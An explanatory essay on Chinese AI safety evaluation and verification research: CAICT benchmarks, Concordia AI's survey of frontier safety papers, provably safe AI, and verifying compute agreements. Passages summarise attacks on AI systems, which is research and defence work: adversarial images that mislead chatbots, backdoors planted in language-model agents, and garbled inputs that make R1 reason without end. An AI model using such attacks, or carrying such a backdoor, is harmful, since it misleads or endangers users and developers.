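Besides writing reports, CAICT runs a safety benchmark for AI models, which it launched in April 2024. It runs the benchmark with an industry alliance, which helps to bring companies in. The first edition covered a broad range of topics, including a model's "appeal for power", according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. ChinAI is a newsletter in which the political scientist Jeffrey Ding translates Chinese writing on AI.

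A May 2025 update to the benchmark covered only hallucination, meaning false or invented statements. In the results CAICT later published, all 15 models had hallucination rates above 10%. Ding first concluded that the benchmark was shrinking, but he withdrew that conclusion in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* after finding detailed tests of coding models that he had missed.

Those tests, released in July 2025, covered two models from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba's Qwen series and four from Zhipu's GLM series. CAICT sorted them into four grades:

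| Grade | Models |
|---|---|
| Controllable risk | 1 |
| Low risk | 3 |
| Medium risk | 9 |
| High risk | 2 |

Eleven of the 15 models were therefore at medium or high risk. The companies are known, but CAICT did not disclose which company most of the results belonged to. Developers could not use the table to avoid the two worst coding models, and outside laboratories could not check those models' grades.

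CAICT reported that one Chinese reasoning model produced harmful content at a rate 200% higher when testers tried to induce it. Increases like this are hard to interpret without the baseline rate and the number of prompts. A 200% increase from 0.1% to 0.3% matters far less than one from 10% to 30%, and a small sample leaves a wide margin of error.

CAICT also worked with Ant Group to test the full-size version of DeepSeek's R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering. The testers found sensitive categories in 6% of the reasoning processes and called this a new kind of content security risk. Here *anquan* means content control, and the same report also covers attacks on models' safeguards.

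One finding in the report resembles academic testing more closely. Researchers at Peking University discovered that a short question about the distance between two paths in a tree, or a string of random garbled characters, could make R1 reason endlessly. Fuzzing of ordinary software began in the same way, by feeding programs meaningless input to see whether they would hang.

For 2026, CAICT invited Chinese companies to register for evaluations in June and July, after which it would publish results and issue certificates. The tests fall into five groups: model safety, development platforms, applications such as AI smartphones, the use of AI for security work, and infrastructure. Because companies choose whether to register, the results may overstate how well the market as a whole would perform.

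CAICT's certificates have little in common with the certificates in robustness research except the name. A CAICT certificate records how a product performed in a set of tests. It can cover things that no robustness certificate covers, such as whether a coding model will help with a harmful request, but it doesn't support conclusions about prompts outside the tests unless the test prompts are a random sample of a wider set.

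The grades also differ from a coverage criterion because they depend on a model's answers rather than its internal activity. This makes them the better guide to danger, but a coverage figure reported alongside them could still show, for example, that two test sets of the same size differ greatly in variety.

### Why the methods have not followed the words

Chinese policy uses the vocabulary of this research and addresses many of the same problems, but there is little sign that it has adopted the methods. The officials' plans and CAICT's evaluations rely on running a system and judging its behaviour, which software engineers would recognise as testing. None of the official tests described here uses a verifier, a PAC guarantee, a coverage criterion or mutation testing.

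Part of the reason is technical. CAICT's January 2026 report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, builds on the 2021 white paper. It acknowledges that testing is harder for AI than in traditional network and data security, and that defences are still exploratory. The report covers the whole AI industry, whose leading products are language models that no verifier can handle.

Weak legal demand is probably another part of the explanation. According to Ding's summary of an interview with Zhang Linghan, who directs an AI governance institute at the China University of Political Science and Law, China's rules for frontier AI do not require regular red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The rules depend mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and on prompt reports to the government. Developers who don't have to red-team their models regularly have even less reason to pay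 for proofs about them.

Small networks in cars, robots and medical devices are a more realistic place to start. A standard for them could require, for example, that a sound verifier prove at least 90% of 1,000 specified test images robust to any change of up to two brightness levels per pixel. It would have to specify the images, the maximum change, the required share and the acceptable kinds of proof. The ISCAS tools could already attempt this task on networks of modest size. Such a requirement would naturally belong in the working group's planned robustness standard. If that standard requires only accuracy under a few known attacks, a network could meet it without any proof of robustness.

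## Contact with the frontier AI safety debate in China

Chinese regulators have adopted the vocabulary of verification research more readily than its methods. The Chinese debate on frontier risks, such as AI-assisted weapons and loss of human control, involves a different and partly independent group of researchers and advisers. If they draw on verification or testing research, there should be evidence of it in the papers on frontier safety, their careers or their arguments.

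### Whom Concordia AI counted

For *The State of AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI collected about 130 preprints and papers on frontier safety released between April 2023 and May 2024 with a substantial contribution from Chinese authors. The average rose from six a month over seven months to nearly 15 a month over the following six.

Concordia then looked for the groups behind the papers. It took the last two or three names on each paper, because the researchers who guide a project usually come last, and called these people "anchor" authors. A group made the list if at least one of its researchers was an anchor author on three or more papers. Eleven groups qualified, including these ten:

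| Institution | Groups |
|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | Natural language processing laboratory; Huang Minlie's group on conversational AI and foundation models |
| Peking University | AI alignment and governance group; computer vision and digital art laboratory |
| Shanghai Jiao Tong University | Generative AI laboratory; AI security laboratory |
| Fudan University | Natural language processing group |
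| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Counted as one group |
| ByteDance | Responsible AI team, whose safety researchers were in the United States |
| Microsoft Research Asia | Counted as one group |

None of the ten is a formal methods or software testing group, but Concordia excluded papers on smaller models, which made this result likely. Concordia gives a similar reason for the small number of interpretability papers, noting that much interpretability research also uses smaller models.

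The three-paper threshold could exclude a group that had only begun to work on frontier models. Sun Meng's group at Peking University wrote ReGA, which recognises harmful prompts, and RACC, which measures the coverage of safety tests for language models. Both papers would qualify by subject, but they appeared after the period that Concordia studied, and two papers would not have met the threshold.

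The list also changes quickly. Concordia's October 2023 edition had 13 groups. Seven months later, Concordia applied a stricter threshold, removed five groups, merged two and added four. Even if no two groups had shared a paper, 33 papers, about a quarter of the total, would have been enough to put all 11 groups on the list. The list therefore shows who led several projects, but a verification researcher could have written a frontier safety paper without appearing on it.

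### Robustness research in the frontier literature

The individual papers show more contact with the safety debate than the list of groups does. Concordia includes a study by Zhu Jun's Tsinghua group and RealAI, a company with roots at the university. The study examines how easily chatbots are misled by altered images. Zhu's group published the momentum attack on image classifiers in 2018.

The researchers could not inspect the internals of Google's Bard, so they created adversarial images using vision models they could inspect, then showed the images to Bard. It described 22% of them wrongly. The same approach succeeded 26% of the time against Microsoft's Bing Chat and 86% of the time against Baidu's ERNIE Bot. The experiment worked because an attack on one network often works on another, which the momentum method was designed to exploit. It applied a technique from the older research, and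 not just its vocabulary, to widely used general-purpose models.

Verification researchers and frontier safety researchers also both study backdoors. Researchers at Peking University and Tencent's WeChat AI planted them, with substantial success, in language-model agents that shop online or use software tools. The VeRe team repaired the same type of fault in much smaller networks. Its method might be useful for frontier safety, but it would first have to work on networks thousands of times larger.

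A shared university is much weaker evidence of contact. Software testing researchers at Tianjin University developed PACE, which estimates a network's accuracy from a few labelled inputs. The university also has a language-processing laboratory whose benchmark, OpenEval, tests models for "power-seeking" and "self-awareness". The language researchers could use a method like PACE to judge fewer replies, but working at the same university does not mean that they do.

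### Growth since 2024

Concordia AI released a new edition in July 2026, according to its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) gives some of the results. Concordia counted 57 frontier safety papers in April 2026, compared with about 36 in June 2025. It identified 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities, and found that the Shanghai AI Laboratory had co-written about one paper in ten.

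The rise of 21 papers is about twice the difference that chance would typically produce between two months at this level. It probably reflects real growth, although conference deadlines can also make some months busier than others. The 2024 figures are averages over several months, so a growth rate calculated from them and the April total would be misleading. The new totals also do not show whether any of the 28 groups works on verification or testing.

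China's share of robustness and safety research is harder to establish than its share of AI research overall. Ling reported in the *South China Morning Post* on an analysis of more than 5,000 papers accepted in 2026 by ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Among the 50 largest contributors, mainland Chinese institutions accounted for about 44% of the total and Hong Kong institutions for 7.7%. The top four were Tsinghua, Shanghai Jiao Tong, Zhejiang and Peking universities.

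Three of those four universities have groups that work on robustness, verification or testing, so a large share of ICLR papers means that China has many researchers close to the subject. That share does not measure how many of them study severe risks, and formal methods and software engineering researchers usually publish elsewhere.

### The dialogues and the Association

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior scientists from China and abroad. *The State of AI Safety in China* names four conveners of the first two meetings, in October 2023 and March 2024: Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin. None of them is best known for work on neural network verification or software testing. Bengio and Russell are AI researchers, Yao is known for the theory of computation and cryptography, and Zhang is a former president of Baidu who leads an AI institute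 at Tsinghua.

Both meetings produced declarations on misuse and loss of control. Researchers had fewer chances to take part in other dialogues. Concordia counted eight dialogues between China and Western countries since 2022 that were mainly about AI, and only two of these focused on frontier safety. Most participants in the wider set of dialogues were experts on foreign policy or the military, and fewer were academic scientists.

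The China AI Safety and Development Association represents China in discussions of frontier AI safety. Leading Chinese institutions launched it at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls it China's self-described counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain, the United States and elsewhere. Those institutes had formed a network without China, and DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) interprets the Association as an attempt to gain China a place in international discussions.

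The Association's membership is limited evidence of whether verification researchers have contact with the frontier safety debate. The Association speaks for China abroad, so it needs well-known scientists and people with diplomatic experience more than specialists in bound propagation. Its prominent members include Yao, the public policy scholar Xue Lan and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. Its member institutions are also so large that their membership doesn't show which of their researchers are involved. Tsinghua, for example, employs robustness researchers, policy scholars and the engineers behind the *cersyve* benchmark.

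In July 2025, the Association hosted the first plenary on AI safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the conference reports that the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned there that AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Tests of what a model knows and whether it refuses to help are relevant to that risk, unlike proofs that small changes to a picture leave its label unchanged.

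### Verification researchers in Singapore

The Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities agreed in 2025, is closer to the verification community's work. It grew out of an April meeting in Singapore of more than 100 researchers and officials, including participants from China and the United States. It treats developing trustworthy AI partly as an engineering problem in which people specify what a system should do, design it accordingly and verify that it meets the specification, a sequence familiar in formal methods.

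At least two contributors are specialists in verification. Luke Ong, at Nanyang Technological University, is known for research on model checking. Djordje Žikelić, at Singapore Management University, develops methods that train a controller together with a certificate of its safety, which a program can then check. *cersyve* addresses the same type of problem. Contributors from mainland China included Xue Lan, who works on public policy, Zhang Ya-Qin, who works on computing, and Huang Minlie, who works on language models and whose group was on Concordia's 2024 list.

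Jun Sun, a testing researcher in Singapore, also moved into agent safety. He had worked with researchers at Zhejiang University on using mutants to detect adversarial examples, and with Tianjin and Zhejiang on the study that found little correlation between coverage and robustness. *AgentSpec* (2025), which he wrote with two colleagues at Singapore Management University, presents a language for rules that an agent must follow. Each rule names an event, a condition to check and a response. For instance, before an agent transfers money, the program could check whether the recipient is new and, if so, ask the user for permission.

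In the researchers' experiments with agents that write and run code, AgentSpec prevented unsafe actions in more than 90% of cases. Like other rule checks on agents, it does not prove any properties of the language model itself.

Similar work could develop within mainland China, where agents have become a major subject of safety policy. According to *AI Safety in China #26*, 13 Chinese companies signed commitments on agent safety in early February 2026, and research teams published technical studies of OpenClaw, a widely used agent. Agents run commands, call other programs and handle untrusted files, so software engineers can apply much of what they already know about testing and security. Agents therefore give them a more natural route into frontier safety than image classifiers did.

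### Joseph Sifakis in Shenzhen

Joseph Sifakis shared the 2007 Turing Award for helping to invent model checking. He spent most of his career in Grenoble, but also has a post at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, where he works on trustworthy autonomous systems. He seems better placed than most to bring formal methods into the Chinese debate on advanced AI.

Sifakis's joint research with ISCAS concerns self-driving cars. In a 2024 study, he and his ISCAS colleagues tested four open autopilots, including Baidu's Apollo, in simulated traffic. They looked for situations where a car must choose between waiting and moving forward, and a safe response is barely possible.

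Braking shows why such situations make good tests. A car travelling at 15 metres a second that can slow by 5 metres a second every second needs 15²/(2 × 5) = 22.5 metres to stop. A test with 200 metres is too easy to reveal much, and one with 20 metres is impossible, so a crash would not be the autopilot's fault. A test with 25 metres is hard but possible to pass. The researchers argue that a car that passes it does not need less critical tests of the same kind.

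The tests revealed accidents, software failures and violations of traffic rules in all four autopilots. These failures are strong evidence of defects, because each occurred in a situation that a competent driver could have handled. Predicting performance on easy tests from hard ones is less certain, because it assumes that the autopilot behaves consistently. A neural network that recognises a car at 25 metres may still miss it at 40.

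Sifakis's work on self-driving cars connects verification with ISCAS and with a serious public risk. But self-driving cars are specialised systems with physical limits and traffic rules that people can write down, which general-purpose models lack. Sifakis, one of the founders of model checking, has also written about the inherent limits of validating intelligent systems and called for new theory to extend rigorous testing, so he does not treat his own method as a ready solution for advanced AI.

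### Provably safe AI

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argue that mathematical proof is the only reliable way to control AI that is more capable than people. They reason that a powerful AI might find ways around any safeguard that depends on outwitting it, but it cannot do something mathematically impossible.

Their proposal relies on separate proof checkers, like those used for programs that language models write. A checker rejects a wrong proof whatever the AI's intentions, so people could let an untrusted AI write both a program and a proof that the program is safe.

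Proving a large neural network safe would remain extremely hard, so Tegmark and Omohundro suggest using the network to learn a task and then extracting what it has learned as ordinary code. Tegmark's group tried this in 2024 on 62 simple tasks, such as adding binary numbers, and their program turned a trained network into working code for 32 of them. This shows extraction is possible, but the tasks are far simpler than holding a conversation or managing a company's computers.

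Bengio, Russell, Tegmark, Omohundro and 13 others set out a broader version in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts:

- **A world model** describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- **A safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** produces a certificate that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

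The certificate may limit the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out. For example, if a verifier shows that each of an agent's actions has at most a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, the chance of any harm over 10,000 actions is at most 1%.

*cersyve*, a benchmark proposed by researchers at Tsinghua and Carnegie Mellon, is a small example of the same structure. It uses the equations for how a machine moves as the world model and the safety limits as the specification.

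Several people connect this programme with the research in earlier sections. Christian Szegedy, one of its authors, led the discovery of adversarial examples. Another, Clark Barrett, helped to develop Reluplex and Marabou, and co-wrote a 2022 paper with Zhang Min of East China Normal University. None of the 17 authors represented a mainland Chinese institution. Zhang is linked to Yao through Barrett and Bengio, but this is weak evidence that ideas spread between them, because similarly short chains link most researchers in computing.

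### Interest in China

Yao is the clearest example of Chinese interest in provably safe AI. At the World AI Conference in July 2024, he discussed provably safe artificial general intelligence as one possible way to deal with the risks of very advanced AI. The idea fits his background in cryptography, which also tries to prove what an adversary cannot do. In July 2025, participants in the dialogue he helps convene met in Shanghai and called for investment in AI that is safe by design.

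These statements by a very influential scientist endorse a goal, not a particular tool from ISCAS or Peking University. A call to invest in an approach also usually means that too few people are working on it.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory also wants to build safety into models from the start, which its director, Zhou Bowen, has described as a move from "making AI safe" to "making safe AI". In 2025, the laboratory introduced SafeWork-R1, a model it trained using several "verifiers", which are programs and other AI models that score answers for qualities such as safety and truthfulness. The training raised the model's average result on safety benchmarks by 46.54% compared with the model it started from. However, such a verifier scores one answer at a time, may score it wrongly, and proves nothing about the model's future answers.

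### Objections and replies

Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof applies to a mathematical description of the world, not to the world itself. Engineers can describe a computer chip very precisely because they designed it to follow simple rules. Nobody can prove that a new molecule is harmless to people, because there is no comparable description of the human body.

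In the earlier example, the verifier put an upper limit of 1% on the probability of harm, provided that the world model was correct. If there is a 5% chance that the world model leaves out something important, the overall limit rises to about 6%. Proving that there is no risk within the model would only lower the limit to 5%, so a better world model would help much more than more precise verification.

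Supporters of guaranteed safety reply that a world model can be cautious instead of complete, including every outcome that scientists consider possible, just as bound propagation encloses a neuron's true values in a larger set. A monitor can also compare the model's predictions with events and switch the AI to a simpler, safer mode if they diverge. Both replies are reasonable for a power station or a warehouse robot, but less convincing for an AI that advises millions of people, because a cautious model would have to allow for so many human reactions that almost nothing could be proved with it.

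Critics also doubt that anyone can write a specification for "harm". Supporters answer that a partial specification can still be useful, such as a rule that a DNA synthesis machine must never produce a sequence on a list of known pathogens. This rule is precise and worth enforcing, although it would not cover new pathogens.

The Chinese research is most relevant to the objection about scale. Experiments at ISCAS, NUDT and Peking University show how hard it is to prove things about large networks. AI has become much better at mathematics since 2023, which makes it easier to find proofs about programs. This helps Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal to replace the network with code, but verifying the network itself still requires considering its many combinations of active neurons. The Chinese results are therefore compatible with the proposal, because if proving things about large networks is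 impractical, there is more reason to prove things about the programs those networks write.

### Verifying an agreement

"Verification" has another meaning in discussions between governments. When the International Dialogues met in Venice in September 2024, participants called for funding for "AI safety and verification" research. They mainly meant methods for checking whether developers had taken the safety measures they promised, and later whether states were keeping their commitments. Possible methods included independent audits, software logs and special features on AI chips.

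Suppose two countries agree to report any training run that uses more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, performs 10²⁰ a second in total, so a run there would reach the limit in a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. An inspector would need reliable records of how many chips were running and for how long, but could do the calculation without knowing anything about the network's weights or behaviour.

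"Verification" can mean proving that a model has a property such as robustness, or checking compliance with an agreement. Compliance does not guarantee that a model is safe, nor does a proof of robustness show that its developer keeps to agreements. The Singapore Consensus uses the word in both senses, including verification as a stage of development and listing verification mechanisms among the subjects on which rival countries might safely cooperate. Mentions of "verification" in such documents may therefore look like references to formal methods but often concern arms control.

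Yao's own research is more relevant to the second meaning. In 1982, he posed the problem of how two millionaires can find out which of them is richer without revealing how much money either has. Techniques that grew out of this problem could in principle let a country show that its use of computing power was below a limit without disclosing the total. They would still depend on trustworthy measurements from the chips.

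Governments have not yet agreed on limits that would require such methods. After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a dialogue on "super intelligence" and a channel for reporting incidents. Lee (2026) notes in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that neither side agreed to slow anything down.

### Why contact has been limited

The best-supported explanation for this limited contact is the systems the field studies. Researchers who verify networks with a few thousand neurons have little to offer someone who wants to know whether a language model will help to make a weapon. If this is the main barrier, groups should join the frontier literature once they start to study large models, and some have. Zhu Jun's group joined through work on adversarial images, and Sun Meng's through work on detectors and coverage for harmful prompts. Concordia's count also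 includes few papers on interpretability, which supports the explanation because interpretability is a different field that studies smaller models.

Shared words such as *anquan* make neural network verification and frontier AI safety look closer than they are. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that Chinese and foreign ideas of safe AI differ fundamentally. Ambiguous terms can mislead outsiders who count papers, but Chinese specialists know whether they are proving a bound or testing a chatbot. Vocabulary therefore explains mistaken reports of contact between the fields better than it explains the lack of contact.

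Formal methods and testing researchers have their own conferences, while most of the groups on Concordia's list publish at conferences on machine learning or language, so each side can easily overlook the other's work. This separation is a fairly minor barrier, though, because the CCF's top class includes conferences in all these fields, and the Peking University group behind MACER published in machine learning venues from the start.

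Chinese robustness researchers could obtain public money without mentioning catastrophic risks. Concordia lists an NSFC call worth 20 million yuan (about 2.8 million dollars) in which one of 11 research directions covered adversarial examples, backdoors, data poisoning, fairness and reliability. The first NSFC call for projects on value alignment was worth 3 million yuan, and two of its six directions concerned safety. If each call divided its money equally among its directions, the larger call would provide about 1.8 million yuan for robustness and related topics, and the value alignment call would provide 1 million yuan for alignment and safety evaluation. Robustness was therefore at least as attractive a subject, and there had been similar calls for it in 2022 and 2023.

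Nick Corvino wrote in the newsletter ChinaTalk, as quoted by EconoTimes, that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money". Foreign nonprofits that want to help must register an office or work through a Chinese partner. By contrast, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme to develop AI with guaranteed safety. A Chinese verification group that wanted to work on the same problem would probably have to persuade a state funder with other priorities to support it.

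AI developers could bring testing research and AI safety together by hiring testing specialists or asking universities for better evidence of safety. Few publish signs of doing so. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies between 2021 and September 2026. It could match published safety results to 31 specific models, only nine of which had results available by the time of release.

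Companies may test their models privately, so the figures do not measure how much testing they do. But they do mean that outside researchers can rarely examine the tests, measure how varied they are or calculate how much confidence the results justify. Chinese testing groups already have methods for these tasks, and unlike proofs of robustness, the methods are not limited to small networks.
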